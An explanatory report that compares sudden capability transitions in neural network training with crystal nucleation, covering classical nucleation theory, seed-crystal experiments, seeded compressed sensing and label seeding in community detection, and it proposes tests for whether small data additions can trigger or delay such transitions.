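# Small data seeds and sudden capability transitions in neural network training

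## Sudden changes in training and the theory of crystal seeds

A neural network may fail at a kind of problem for most of its training and then, within a short stretch, come to solve nearly every instance of it. A capability transition is a change in what a network can do that takes a small fraction of the training time before it. Crystals can appear in a similar way. A supersaturated solution, which contains more dissolved material than it can hold in the long run, may stay clear for days and then crystallise within minutes, and a crystal too small to see can start the process. This similarity raises a practical question about training data. If a network trains on a million examples and suddenly acquires a skill at step 100,000, could an engineer bring that moment forward to step 10,000 by adding two hundred well-chosen examples, or prevent it by removing two hundred?

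A neural network computes an output from an input using many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, does this in many small steps. At each step, the program draws a random batch of examples from the training data, computes for every weight the direction that would reduce the loss on that batch, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. The learning rate sets the size of the move. Because each batch is a different sample, the steps contain random noise, which physicists often compare to temperature. Researchers set aside other examples, the test data, to check whether the network also works on examples it was not trained on. A network that has only memorised its training data can have almost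 no loss on that data and still fail on the test data.

Many of these networks are transformers, the type behind today's language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and the weights determine which earlier tokens count. Grokking is a sudden improvement on unseen examples long after the network has fitted its training examples. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. These heads can also form suddenly, within a short part of training.

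This report distinguishes data seeds from initialisation seeds, because only a data seed could correspond to a seed crystal. A data seed is a small, deliberate addition to, removal from or re-weighting of training data, meant to change whether or when a transition happens. An initialisation seed, which programmers simply call a "seed", is the random number that fixes a network's starting weights and the order of its data. Changing it repeats an experiment with different random choices and adds no information about the task.

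A loose comparison between crystals and neural networks can't be tested, but the theory of how crystals start to form has formulas, and these lead to predictions that an experiment on a network can contradict.

### The cost of a small crystal

Classical nucleation theory is the standard account of how the first speck of a crystal forms. Sosso, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Crystal Nucleation in Liquids*, trace it to Volmer and Weber in the 1920s and to earlier ideas of Gibbs. Physicists devised it for droplets condensing from vapour, but most of it also applies to liquids below their freezing point and to supersaturated solutions.

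Water at −10 °C would be more stable as ice, yet it can stay liquid for a long time. The liquid is then metastable, meaning that it persists because a barrier separates it from the more stable state. The barrier comes from the surface of the new crystal. Every molecule inside a piece of ice lowers the free energy, which falls in any change that happens by itself at constant temperature and pressure, but the boundary between ice and water raises it. A very small piece is nearly all boundary, so the free energy rises overall when a crystal starts to form.

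The theory treats this first piece, the nucleus, as a ball of ordinary crystal with a sharp edge. Two quantities describe the balance. The driving force Δg is the free energy released when one cubic metre of crystal forms. The surface energy γ is the free energy needed to make one square metre of boundary. A ball of radius r has the surface 4πr² and the volume (4/3)πr³, so forming it changes the free energy by

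ΔG(r) = 4πr²γ − (4/3)πr³Δg

The surface term grows with the square of the radius and the volume term with its cube. The sum therefore rises, reaches a peak and then falls without limit. At the peak the slope, 8πrγ − 4πr²Δg, is zero, and solving for r gives the critical radius

r* = 2γ/Δg

Putting this radius back into the first formula gives the height of the peak, which is the barrier:

ΔG* = 16πγ³/(3Δg²)

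A nucleus with a radius below the critical value r* lowers the free energy by shrinking, and a larger one by growing. Doubling the driving force halves r* and cuts the free-energy barrier to a quarter.

Nothing pushes a nucleus up the first half of this hill except chance. Molecules join and leave at random, and once in a long while a run of arrivals carries a nucleus over the top. The rate of such events, per cubic metre and second, is

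J = A exp(−ΔG*/kT)

where T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, and kT is the typical energy of thermal motion. The prefactor A combines three things, as Sosso and colleagues explain: the number of places where a nucleus can form, the speed at which molecules attach, and a correction for nuclei that pass the top and shrink anyway. Because the barrier sits inside an exponential, small changes in it matter far more than changes in A.

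The driving force depends on how far the system is from equilibrium. In a cooled liquid, it is roughly proportional to the supercooling, the number of degrees below the melting point. For a solution, *Liquid-Liquid Phase Separation in Nucleation Process of Biomineralization* gives it as kT ln(S)/v, where v is the volume of a molecule in the crystal and S is the supersaturation, the concentration divided by the concentration at saturation. A larger driving force usually means a shorter wait. Strongly supercooled liquids are an exception because their molecules move more slowly. Sosso and colleagues describe a nucleation rate that first rises with supercooling and then falls. Solutions usually show no such maximum.

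If nuclei form independently and at a constant rate J per unit volume, the chance that a sample of volume V has formed none after a time t is exp(−JVt). A sample that has stayed liquid for ten hours is then no closer to freezing than a fresh one. *Template-Assisted Crystallization Behavior in Stirred Solutions of the Monoclonal Antibody Anti-CD20* reports how widely the waits varied in 16 identical trials with a dissolved antibody. The quickest vial took 12.3 hours to show crystals, the median was 26.3 hours, and three vials had none after 48 hours. If the waits were purely exponential with that median, about four of the 16 vials would have shown crystals before 12.3 hours, but none did, probably because a nucleus can't be seen until it has grown. *Rapid Assessment of Crystal Nucleation and Growth Kinetics* therefore splits the measured time into a random wait for the first nucleus and a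 growth time that is about the same in every vial.

Freezing is a first-order transition, a discontinuous change between two states that can coexist, with metastability and hysteresis. Hysteresis means that the present state depends on the path taken, so the forward and backward transitions happen at different settings. In *Probing the critical nucleus size in tetrahydrofuran clathrate hydrate formation*, Xue, Li and colleagues (2024) followed a mixture of water and the solvent tetrahydrofuran, which together form a crystal called a hydrate. On one of the surfaces they used, the hydrate appeared at −9.4 °C during cooling and melted at 4.4 °C during warming. Between those temperatures, the sample could be liquid or solid, depending only on its history. A sample can still be affected by its earlier crystallization after it melts, which the paper calls a memory effect. To erase this effect,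 the experimenters held each melted sample at 30 °C for half an hour before the next cycle.

Metastability ends at the spinodal, where the barrier vanishes and the old state becomes unstable even without a seed. The classical formula does not predict such a point, because the barrier it gives, 16πγ³/(3Δg²), stays above zero for any finite driving force. Physicists still dispute whether supercooled liquids have a spinodal. The clearest examples are mean-field systems, in which every part interacts with every other, so there is no local neighbourhood where a small nucleus could form.

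### Water at 20 and 40 degrees below freezing

To see how steep these relations are, take γ = 0.03 J/m² for the boundary between ice and water, and assume that the heat of fusion (the heat water releases on freezing) stays constant at about 3.1 × 10⁸ J per cubic metre of ice. The driving force is then this heat multiplied by the supercooling and divided by the melting temperature, 273 K.

| | 20 °C below freezing | 40 °C below freezing |
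|---|---|---|
| Driving force Δg | 2.2 × 10⁷ J/m³ | 4.5 × 10⁷ J/m³ |
| Critical radius r* | 2.7 nm | 1.3 nm |
| Molecules in the critical nucleus | about 2,500 | about 310 |
| Barrier in pure water | about 260 kT | about 70 kT |
| Barrier on a surface with a 60° contact angle | about 40 kT | about 11 kT |

Cooling the water by another twenty degrees lowers the barrier by about 190 kT. If the prefactor stayed the same, the rate would rise by more than eighty orders of magnitude. This is why very pure water seems to have a definite freezing point far below 0 °C, even though the rate in the theory changes smoothly with temperature.

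Computer simulations give values close to those in the first column. In *Homogeneous ice nucleation at moderate supercooling from molecular simulation*, Sanz, Vega and colleagues (2013) placed balls of ice in simulated water and looked for the temperature at which each ball neither grew nor melted. At 19.5 degrees of supercooling, the critical ball had a radius of 2.9 nm and about 3,200 molecules, and the barrier was 275 kT in one model of water and 261 kT in another. They concluded that within 20 degrees of freezing, all the water on Earth, if pure, would not produce one critical nucleus in the age of the universe, so any ice that forms in that range must start on a foreign surface or particle.

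The agreement with the table is partly luck. Sanz and colleagues warn that a constant heat of fusion is a poor approximation for water, and their driving force at this temperature is about a fifth lower than the approximation gives. Their surface energy is also lower, at about 0.025 J/m², and the two differences almost cancel in the formula for the barrier.

Help usually comes from a foreign surface, such as a dust grain, a scratch in the glass or a fragment of a bacterium. A nucleus that sits on a surface needs less new boundary. Its shape is a cap cut from a ball, and the contact angle θ, measured at the rim, expresses how well the crystal spreads over the surface: a small angle means a flat cap and a good fit. For a flat surface the barrier is the old one multiplied by

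f(θ) = (2 + cos θ)(1 − cos θ)²/4

At a contact angle of 60 degrees, this factor is 0.156. The critical radius of curvature does not change, but the cap contains only 0.156 times as many molecules as the full ball, about 390 instead of the 2,500 in the table. The barrier at 20 degrees of supercooling drops from 260 kT to 40 kT, which is lower than the barrier in pure water at 40 degrees of supercooling, so a mediocre surface lowers the barrier more than twenty degrees of extra cooling does. At a contact angle of zero, the factor is zero and there is no barrier. A large crystal of the substance itself comes close to this limit.

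### What a seed crystal does

A seed crystal larger than the critical size removes the wait for the new phase to cross the barrier by chance. The driving force still comes entirely from the state of the liquid. In an unsaturated solution, S is below one and its logarithm is negative, so the volume term raises the free energy, as the surface term does, and a seed crystal of any size dissolves. Beyond the spinodal, where one exists, a seed crystal is unnecessary because every small fluctuation grows.

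Between these limits the size of the seed matters. Sanz and colleagues placed a ball of ice in a model of water that melts at 252 K. The ball had about 7,900 molecules once its surface had settled. It grew at 235 K but melted at 240 K, even though 240 K is twelve degrees below the melting point and ice is the stable state there. They also ran 30 simulations of a smaller ball at its own critical temperature, all from the same starting point. The ball grew in about half of them and eventually melted in the rest.

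Xue and colleagues found the same kind of threshold in the laboratory, with foreign particles in place of seed crystals. They fixed flakes of graphene oxide, a sheet-like form of carbon, to glass and cooled the tetrahydrofuran mixture on top. At one density of flakes and one cooling rate, the hydrate formed at about −15.5 °C with flakes 31 nm wide, the same as on bare glass. With 38 nm flakes it formed at about −9.5 °C, and 46 nm flakes raised the temperature little further. When they varied the conditions, each size of flake began to work at its own supercooling, 20.8 degrees for the 31 nm flakes, 17.0 for the 38 nm and 14.6 for the 46 nm. Width times supercooling was about 650 in every case. The critical size was therefore inversely proportional to the driving force, as r* = 2γ/Δg predicts. This is better evidence for the formula than the threshold alone, which could have had many causes.

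Once growth is under way, the original seed crystal hardly matters. In a stirred vial, a single crystal that is large enough can produce many others, a process known as secondary nucleation. *Rapid Assessment of Crystal Nucleation and Growth Kinetics* treats the appearance of the resulting cloud of small crystals as the moment when crystallisation becomes visible.

A seed crystal can also influence which crystal structure forms. Many substances have polymorphs, which are different crystal arrangements of the same molecule, and a seed of one polymorph favours the growth of that polymorph. The seed's structure matters as well as its size. Sosso and colleagues describe simulations of a simple liquid in which clusters of only about ten particles promoted crystallisation when their arrangement resembled that of the final crystal. Clusters with icosahedral symmetry, which differs from the crystal's,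 did not substantially promote it.

The best-documented industrial case is the ulcer drug ranitidine hydrochloride. *Disappearing Polymorphs Revisited* (Bučar, Lancaster and Bernstein, 2015) recounts how chemists at a Glaxo subsidiary made it by one recipe for nearly four years and always got the same crystals, Form 1. On 15 April 1980, a batch showed an unfamiliar peak in its infrared spectrum. The next four batches contained more and more of a new crystal, Form 2, and after that the recipe no longer produced Form 1. When Glaxo's patent on Form 1 was about to expire, rival firms tried the recipe and got almost exclusively Form 2. One of them, Novopharm, argued in court that the recipe had always produced Form 2. Glaxo replied that seed crystals of Form 2 had contaminated the rivals' laboratories. In 1993, two postdoctoral researchers at Oxford had followed the recipe from its first step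 and obtained Form 1 three times, and Glaxo won the case.

Nobody saw the seed crystals in that case, but Bučar and colleagues, who had been involved in the litigation, argue that invisible seeds are plausible. A crystal just visible to the naked eye contains about 10¹⁶ molecules. Even if a critical nucleus needed a few million molecules, the largest estimate they cite, a speck too small to see could contain enough for up to 10¹⁰ nuclei. They add that not every substance need behave this way, and that chemists often make several forms of a compound side by side without trouble.

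Seeding biases which crystal form appears, but a strong enough change in conditions can override that bias. In the drug ritonavir, a more stable crystal form also displaced the first one. *Predicting the ritonavir crisis by revisiting the polymorph landscape* uses measured solubilities to put the difference in stability at 2 to 3 kJ per mole, only about one kT per molecule. *Influence of Solvent Selection on the Crystallizability and Polymorphic Selectivity* reports that very fast cooling brought the lost form back, even from material that had started as the new form, and attributes this to the high supersaturation. Sacchi, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Crystal size, shape, and conformational changes drive both the disappearance and reappearance*, obtained either form on demand by grinding under controlled conditions.

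### Keeping crystals from starting

If foreign surfaces start most crystals, then removing them should keep a liquid metastable. Huang, Yarmush and Usta (2018), in *Long-term deep-supercooling of large-volume water and red cell suspensions*, tested this on the surface between water and air. They cooled 1 ml tubes of very pure water to −13 °C, and more than 90% froze within a day. When they covered the water with a layer of oil, most samples stayed liquid for a week. The oil had to cover the surface completely, but adding more did not help further. More viscous sealing liquids generally did no better, so damping vibrations does not explain the effect.

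Their largest samples held 100 ml, and at −16 °C about 46% of those under paraffin oil froze on the first day. Yet none froze after the third day, and 8 of 35 were still liquid after 100 days. A constant freezing rate cannot explain this, because if each sample had a 46% chance of freezing every day, the odds of a given sample lasting 100 days would be about one in 10²⁶. Huang and colleagues suggest that some samples contained impurities and froze soon, while others had far fewer impurities and a much lower freezing rate. Samples that look identical may have different barriers to freezing, so their waiting times may vary because of these differences as well as chance.

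Inhibitors instead leave the liquid supercooled and hinder the growth of crystals that have already formed. Antifreeze proteins do this in nature. *Ice Inhibition for Cryopreservation*, a survey of ways to protect frozen cells and tissues, lists graphene oxide among the artificial substitutes because it slows the growth of ice crystals and changes their shape. Xue and colleagues used the same material to start crystals. An additive can thus help crystals form but hinder their growth, and its net effect depends on which step takes longer.

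Removing the few training examples from which an ability could start is like removing nucleation sites, and adding examples that make the ability less useful while it is still weak is like adding an inhibitor. Both would delay a transition, so an experimenter who records only when the transition happens could not tell them apart.

### Where the theory fails

Classical theory predicts the shape of the barrier roughly correctly but is badly wrong about the rate. *Imperfectly coordinated water molecules pave the way for homogeneous ice nucleation* (2023) simulated ice at 46 degrees of supercooling and found a free-energy curve that the classical formula fits reasonably well. The fit gave a critical size of 183 molecules, and an independent method gave 188. The fitted barrier was 27 kT, whereas the round figures used for the table above would give about 54 kT at that temperature, with nearly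 the same critical size.

Errors of this kind greatly change the predicted rate. Simulations by Sanz and colleagues at 19.5 degrees of supercooling give a prefactor A of roughly 4 × 10³⁶ per cubic metre per second. Multiplying this by exp(−70) gives about 10⁶ nuclei per cubic metre per second at 40 degrees of supercooling, whereas experiments near that temperature find about 10¹⁴. Lowering γ from 0.030 to 0.027 J/m² would close this gap of eight orders of magnitude, and measured values of γ range from 0.025 to 0.035 J/m². An experimenter can therefore make the theory fit almost any rate by choosing γ after the rate has been measured.

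More elaborate calculations have the same problem. Sosso and colleagues compare published rates for ice and find that laboratory measurements agree with one another to within one or two orders of magnitude, while simulations differ from them by about ten orders of magnitude at 30 to 50 degrees of supercooling. An error of 6 or 7% in γ is enough to shift a computed rate by nine orders of magnitude. They also suspect that some of the better agreement between simulation and experiment, including that of Sanz and colleagues, comes from errors that cancel.

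Measured and simulated nucleation rates disagree even for a very simple material. Colloidal hard spheres are microscopic plastic balls suspended in a liquid, and they interact only by bumping into one another. *Narrowing down the cause of the hard-sphere nucleation discrepancy* (Kürten, Castagnède and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two rates still differ by more than ten orders of magnitude at low supersaturation. This conflict between experiment and simulation is not by itself evidence against the classical theory. The researchers counted small nuclei under a microscope and found free energies within about one kT of the simulated ones, a difference that would change the rate by a factor of less than three. They could not observe nuclei at the top of the barrier, and the cause of the discrepancy is still unknown.

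Classical nucleation theory can get the barrier right but the path wrong. In *A Two-parameter Extension of Classical Nucleation Theory*, Lutsko and Durán-Olivencia (2014) modelled dissolved proteins with two variables instead of the classical theory's one. They found that the classical theory underestimates the time a critical cluster takes to form by a factor of 100, and traced the difference to the cluster's more complex motion.

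Two-step nucleation is a deeper problem for the original theory, which allows for only one barrier. In many solutions the molecules first gather into a dense, disordered droplet and only later form a crystal inside it, so there is one barrier for density and another for order. *Temperature-dependent kinetic pathways of heterogeneous ice nucleation* lists nanoparticles, proteins and ionic compounds among the substances in which researchers have reported two or more steps. If the density barrier causes the delay, an additive that helps with ordering may not shorten it. The same could hold for a network that has to acquire one component before another becomes useful.

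Theory offers little guidance on what makes a good starting surface, either. Researchers long favoured the explanation that atoms in a good surface are spaced much like those in the crystal, and the best surface had only a small mismatch in the simple liquids that Sosso and colleagues review. The rule does not hold for ice. According to *Brief Overview of Ice Nucleation*, there is still no comprehensive theory of why some substances start ice and others do not, and no method for designing one that will.

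### Five tests

The theory of crystal seeds is numerically inaccurate even for water, so we should not expect accurate numbers from it for neural networks. Its qualitative relations carry over, but the terms need translating. An order parameter is a measured quantity that is near zero before a transition and clearly above zero after it, such as the amount of crystal in a vial. In a network, it may be accuracy on test data or the strength of one attention head. The driving force becomes the reduction in loss that the new ability would bring, and the barrier becomes a rise in loss on the way to that ability. The effective temperature is the strength of the noise in stochastic gradient descent, which is roughly the learning rate divided by the batch size.

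The tests below don't include a long wait followed by a fast change, because that is the pattern to be explained. It could also occur because the network is crossing a nearly flat region with no barrier, or because it is improving steadily in a way the chosen measurement doesn't detect. Each test distinguishes nucleation from at least one such alternative.

1. Random waiting times governed by a barrier. Repeated runs should differ widely in when the transition comes. After subtraction of a fixed growth time, the waits should follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. More noise should shorten the average wait exponentially. The repeats need care. A new initialisation seed changes the starting weights, so the runs may have different barriers, like the water samples of Huang and colleagues. Keeping the starting weights and changing only the order of the data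 is the cleaner experiment.

2. Hysteresis. An experimenter can slowly raise the share of examples that reward an ability until it appears, then lower the share again while training the same network. If a barrier separates the two states, the ability should disappear at a clearly lower share than the one at which it appeared. Any slow system lags behind a changing setting, so the sweep has to be repeated at several speeds. An ordinary lag shrinks towards zero as the sweep slows down. A barrier leaves a gap that shrinks only a little with each tenfold slowing, because the rate depends so steeply on the driving force.

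3. A critical size. A data seed below some size should have no lasting effect, and one above it should set off the whole transition. The threshold should also fall as the driving force rises, as it did for the graphene oxide flakes. An effect that grows in proportion to the number of added examples points to ordinary learning.

4. Growth after the seed is withdrawn. Once the new state has passed the critical size, the experimenter can take the added examples out again and the ability should continue to grow on the remaining data. Taken out earlier, they should leave an ability that fades. This test has a condition attached. The remaining data must still reward the ability, just as a solution must stay supersaturated for its crystals to grow.

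5. A limited range of conditions in which seeds work. With too little driving force, a data seed of any size should fail, and the ability should fade as soon as the added examples are gone. With a great deal of driving force the transition should come promptly with or without help. Data seeds should make a large difference only in between, where the new state is better but the unaided wait is long compared with the length of the training run. An intervention that speeds up learning by the same factor under all conditions fails this test, however useful it may be.

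## Compressed sensing: a computation seeded on purpose

The five tests look for nucleation in systems that nobody designed to show it. In one case, physicists instead used the theory of crystal seeds to design a computation that would nucleate. They were working on compressed sensing, which means recovering a signal from fewer measurements than it has entries. Krzakala, Mézard and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical-physics-based reconstruction in compressed sensing*, found that a good algorithm for this problem gets trapped much as a supercooled liquid does, and they freed it by adding a seed.

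### Recovering a signal from too few measurements

The signal is a list s of N numbers. Each measurement is a weighted sum of these numbers, so M measurements give M linear equations, y = Fs, where y is the list of measurements and F is the known table of weights. When M is smaller than N, infinitely many lists satisfy the equations. Compressed sensing can still recover the signal because many signals consist mostly of zeros in suitable coordinates. Photographs nearly do, which is also why they compress well. Engineers use the method to shorten magnetic resonance scans and to build single-pixel cameras.

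The difficulty depends on the density ρ, which is the share of entries that are not zero, and the measurement rate α = M/N. In principle, a rate just above the density is enough, because one could try every possible set of positions for the non-zero entries and only the right set would give consistent equations. The number of sets grows exponentially with N, so this search is infeasible in practice. The most widely used fast method, ℓ1 minimisation, chooses the solution whose absolute values have the smallest sum. At a density of 0.4, this method needs a rate of about 0.75, nearly twice the theoretical minimum.

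Krzakala and colleagues used belief propagation, a message-passing algorithm that keeps an estimate and an uncertainty for every entry. It repeatedly updates each one from the measurements and the other estimates until the values stop changing. At the same density of 0.4, it needs a rate of about 0.59.

*Probabilistic Reconstruction in Compressed Sensing* (Krzakala, Mézard and colleagues, 2012), a longer paper by the same group, traces this gap to a first-order transition. The group computed the free entropy at every distance D between a candidate signal and the true one. Free entropy works like free energy with the sign reversed, so the stable states are peaks instead of valleys. The algorithm starts far from the true signal and climbs. Above a rate of 0.59, the only peak is at D = 0, and the algorithm reaches it. Between 0.40 and 0.59, the peak at D = 0 is still the highest, but the algorithm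 reaches a lower peak first and stops there. Below 0.40, the highest peak is no longer at D = 0, and no method can recover the true signal. The rate of 0.59 is therefore a spinodal, and the trapped algorithm is in a metastable state that it can't escape by chance, because it has no thermal noise.

The trap depends on the algorithm as well as the problem. Zdeborová and Krzakala (2015), in *Statistical physics of inference*, give the example of XOR-SAT, a system of equations about whether sums are odd or even. Message passing always gets trapped in it, however many equations there are per unknown, but ordinary elimination of variables solves it quickly.

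### Why a fully connected system cannot nucleate

A real liquid would eventually escape from such a state. The critical radius of a crystal does not depend on the size of the container, so a nucleus of that size has a fixed chance of appearing in each cubic centimetre. This reasoning assumes that a large nucleus has little surface relative to its volume. It does not apply to ordinary compressed sensing, which is a mean-field system because every measurement involves every entry. A group of correct entries therefore has no interior where it is protected from the wrong ones.

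The Curie–Weiss magnet is a simple example. It has N spins, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1). Every spin interacts with every other with strength J/N, which favours pairs that point the same way, and an external field h favours up. Suppose that all spins are down and k of them turn up. This creates k(N − k) unlike pairs, each of which costs 2J/N, while each turned spin gains 2h from the field. The energy changes by

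ΔE(k) = 2Jk(1 − k/N) − 2hk

For a small group, the first term is almost 2Jk. It plays the role of the surface energy, but it grows in proportion to the number of turned spins, just as the gain does. The energy rises until k = N(1 − h/J)/2, which is just under half of all the spins when the field is weak, so the critical nucleus is a fixed share of the whole system.

Heat lowers the barrier without changing this relation. With energies in units of kT, the free energy per spin is

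f(m) = −Jm²/2 − hm − s(m)

where m is the average spin and s(m) is the entropy of the mixture of up and down spins. For J = 1.4 and h = 0.05, the formula gives a metastable state at m = −0.78, a better state at m = 0.84, and a peak between them at m = −0.13. The peak is 0.043 above the metastable state. A magnet with 1,000 spins therefore faces a barrier of 43 kT and one with 10,000 spins a barrier of 430 kT, so the wait grows exponentially with the size of the system.

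A strong enough field removes the barrier. For J above 1, Zdeborová and Krzakala give the spinodal field as

h_s = √(J(J − 1)) − artanh √((J − 1)/J)

which is about 0.15 for J = 1.4. Without a seed, the whole magnet needs a field at least this strong if it is to turn within a reasonable time.

### Adding a seed and a path

A chain of such magnets can flip in a much weaker field. Zdeborová and Krzakala show a simulation with J = 1.4 and blocks of 100 spins, in which each block interacts only with blocks up to five places away. All spins started down. The field was 0.05 along most of the chain, a third of the spinodal value, but 0.3 in about ten blocks. Because 0.3 is above the spinodal value, those blocks flipped up, and the up state then spread along the chain as a wave, in a time proportional to the number of blocks. *Dynamics and termination cost of spatially coupled mean-field models*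 (2013) accounts for the seed by averaging the field over the whole chain. By its formula, ten seeded blocks in a chain of 801 raise the average only from 0.05 to about 0.053.

Krzakala and colleagues applied the same idea to measurements. They divided the signal into equal blocks and gave each block its own group of measurements. Each group also covered the entries of the previous block, with large weights, and those of the next block, with small weights. The first block got extra measurements. Engineers had developed a similar construction, called spatial coupling, for error-correcting codes.

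In one experiment, the signal had 50,000 entries, 40% of them nonzero, divided into 20 blocks. The first block had as many measurements as entries. The whole signal had 0.5 measurements per entry, which left about 0.47 per entry in each of the other blocks, below the 0.59 that ordinary message passing needs. The algorithm recovered the first block, then the second, and after a little more than 300 iterations it had recovered the whole signal exactly. The extra measurements in the first block made up about 5% of the total.

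*Information-Theoretically Optimal Compressed Sensing via Spatial Coupling and Approximate Message Passing* (Donoho, Javanmard and Montanari, 2011) explains how the solution spreads. Once the algorithm has recovered the first entries, it can subtract their contribution from every measurement that includes them. The next entries then effectively have more measurements than recovery requires, so the algorithm recovers them too, and the process repeats from left to right.

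More careful settings come closer to the limit. For a density of 0.4, Krzakala and colleagues list a design with 20 blocks, with a rate of 0.7 in the first block and 0.412 in the others, which gives an overall rate of 0.426.

| Method, at density 0.4 | Measurement rate | Measurements for 50,000 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search (the limit) | 0.40 | 20,000 |
| Seeded message passing | 0.426 | 21,300 |
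| Ordinary message passing | 0.59 | 29,500 |
| ℓ1 minimisation | 0.75 | 37,500 |

The group first supported its result with simulations and with calculations from statistical physics that were not fully rigorous. While the group's first paper was under review, Donoho and colleagues proved the central claim, that as the signal grows, a coupled design lets message passing succeed at any rate above the signal's information dimension. For a signal whose non-zero entries vary continuously, this dimension equals the density. Their proof constructs a function that the algorithm can always decrease until it is close to the true signal, so no metastable state can trap it. The proof holds only for very large signals and does not specify a minimum size, and the algorithm must be given, at least approximately, the distribution of the signal's values.

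### When a seed helps

Krzakala and colleagues name three requirements for seeding. The correct solution must be better than the trapped state, so that there is a driving force. One part of the system must already be in the correct state. That part must interact with the rest in a way that lets it grow.

ℓ1 minimisation does not meet the first requirement. Its transition at a rate of 0.75 is continuous, with no better state behind a barrier. The group calculated that it performs slightly worse with seeded measurements than with ordinary ones. The signal and the number of measurements were the same as for message passing, so the benefit of the seed depends on the kind of transition the algorithm undergoes.

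Measurement noise gives a more direct test, because it can remove the driving force while leaving the seed in place. The group simulated 100 blocks with a fully measured first block. With a noise standard deviation of 0.001, the wave crossed the whole signal. At 0.01, it stopped after solving the first few blocks. The trapped state had become the better one at that noise level, so even an exhaustive search would not have helped. A seed crystal also fails to grow in an unsaturated solution, but the crystal dissolves, whereas the first block stays solved because of its own measurements.

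The group tried several rates on a standard test picture of a head, 128 pixels square, whose density was about 0.15 after a simple transformation. At a rate of 0.4, ordinary message passing recovered the picture without a seed. At 0.3 and 0.2, only the seeded version recovered it. At 0.1, which is below the density, every method failed. This pattern meets the fifth test, because the seed mattered only between the limit and the spinodal.

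A neural network can also change without crossing a barrier. *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) reports that correlations between neurons' activities change sharply early in training, and classes this change as continuous. If that classification is right, the argument about ℓ1 minimisation implies that a data seed could not trigger the change.

### Revealing a few labels

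The seed in compressed sensing sits in one place, but researchers in community detection have studied the effect of small pieces of information scattered at random. Community detection means working out from a network's links which group each node belongs to. In *Phase transitions in semisupervised clustering of sparse networks*, Zhang, Moore and Zdeborová (2014) gave the algorithm the true group of some of the nodes as well as the links. They mostly used artificial networks, in which the chance of a link between two nodes depends only on whether they belong to the same group.

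Without labels, the algorithm does no better than chance when the strength of the group structure is below a threshold. With two groups, the transition at this threshold is continuous, and revealing any fixed share of the labels, however small, removes it. Accuracy then changes smoothly with the strength of the structure.

With more than four groups, the transition is first-order, so accuracy jumps. Near the transition, there is a range in which the links contain enough information to find the groups, but the algorithm stays in an uninformed state where every node seems equally likely to belong to each group. Revealing a few labels shifts the jump without removing it. Zhang and colleagues examined this most closely in a related problem with 100,000 nodes and five colours, where links join only nodes of different colours. As they revealed more labels, the range in which both the uninformed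 and accurate states could exist narrowed, and it vanished once about 6% of the nodes had labels. Beyond that share, accuracy rose smoothly.

A large enough data seed might therefore not only bring a transition forward but also make it gradual, and so easier to watch and to predict. A crystal seed needs a certain number of molecules whatever the size of the vessel, but the number of labels needed here grows with the network: 6% of the nodes is 6,000 labels in this network and 60,000 in one ten times as large. Random networks of this type also have no local neighbourhoods, because the number of nodes at the edge of any large region is comparable to the number inside. Scattered labels therefore have to influence the whole network at once.

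Labels can also change which solution the algorithm finds. Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,222 political blogs from around the 2004 US election. With few labels, it often separated blogs with many links from blogs with few, but with enough labels, it separated liberal blogs from conservative ones. When the algorithm also had to learn the link probabilities, the labels made the political division the better of the two solutions. A seed crystal can't do this, because it doesn't change the relative stability of the two states.

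### What a neighbourhood in a neural network could be

A measurement in compressed sensing has the same form as a training example. Its known weights correspond to the inputs, its result to the desired output, and the unknown signal to the network's weights. The seeded design is thus a training set for a network with a single linear unit. *Bayes-Optimal Estimation in Generalized Linear Models via Spatial Coupling* (Pascual Cobo, Hsieh and Venkataramanan, 2023) extends the proof to outputs that pass through a known non-linear function, such as the rectifier, which replaces negative values with zero and is common in neural networks. It proves that a coupled design can bring the error arbitrarily close to the best achievable with ordinary random inputs.

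This is the closest proven case to a data seed, but it requires control over all the inputs, because each example must involve only neighbouring blocks of weights. It also uses message passing instead of stochastic gradient descent. In an ordinary densely connected network, each unit receives signals from every unit in the previous layer, and a single example can change most of the weights. Two hundred extra examples might then act as a small increase in data for the whole network instead of a seed from which learning spreads.

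The mean-field argument implies that if a wide network were trapped like the Curie–Weiss magnet, and the noise did not grow with its width, the time to escape without help would increase exponentially with the width. Large networks do acquire abilities suddenly within ordinary training runs, so either their barriers do not grow with width as the magnet's does with size, or training carries them past a spinodal, or there is no barrier. Measuring the escape time at several widths could narrow down these possibilities.

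Layers are the most obvious candidate for a neighbourhood, since each layer of a deep network connects to the next. But the resemblance to the chain of magnets may be superficial. Every block of a compressed signal has its own measurements and poses the same kind of problem, whereas a network usually receives its target only at the last layer, and different layers compute different things. The idea that a solution could spread from layer to layer like a wave is conjecture.

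Related tasks are another candidate. A network that can add two-digit numbers may need only a small change to add three-digit ones, and the ability might spread this way through a family of tasks. Calling this nucleation is also conjecture, because easier tasks could help through ordinary learning without any barrier.

There is firmer support for skills that build on other skills. *The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) summarises theorems about functions that a network can learn in stages. If each stage adds at most one new input, the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, d. If a stage requires ℓ new inputs at once, with ℓ at least 2, the number of training steps grows roughly as d^(ℓ−1) in the settings covered by the proofs. With 100 inputs, that factor is 100 for two new inputs and a million for four. Examples that reward an intermediate stage could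 therefore replace one large stage with several smaller ones.

Dong also trained small transformers on tasks that require several parts to work together. The wait was 1.19 to 1.37 times as long for a network that had two of the five parts it needed as for one that had none of the three it needed. The wait thus depended mainly on how many parts were missing, and finished parts counted as progress. The necessary neighbourhood may therefore be defined by the order in which parts depend on one another, rather than by their physical arrangement. This is also possible in compressed sensing, where Krzakala and colleagues built a design in which each block shares measurements with all the earlier ones. The solution spread faster as the solved part grew.

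These results on skills do not establish nucleation. In one of Dong's tasks, the network must report whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd, and knowing all but one of those bits gives no information about the answer. A partly built solution therefore does not reduce the loss, but it need not raise it. Dong calls the resulting delay a barrier and gives it a rate formula like that of nucleation theory, with the number of missing parts in place of the surface energy. By the definition used for crystals, it may be a flat region rather than a barrier.

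## Barriers, saddles and flat regions in the loss landscape

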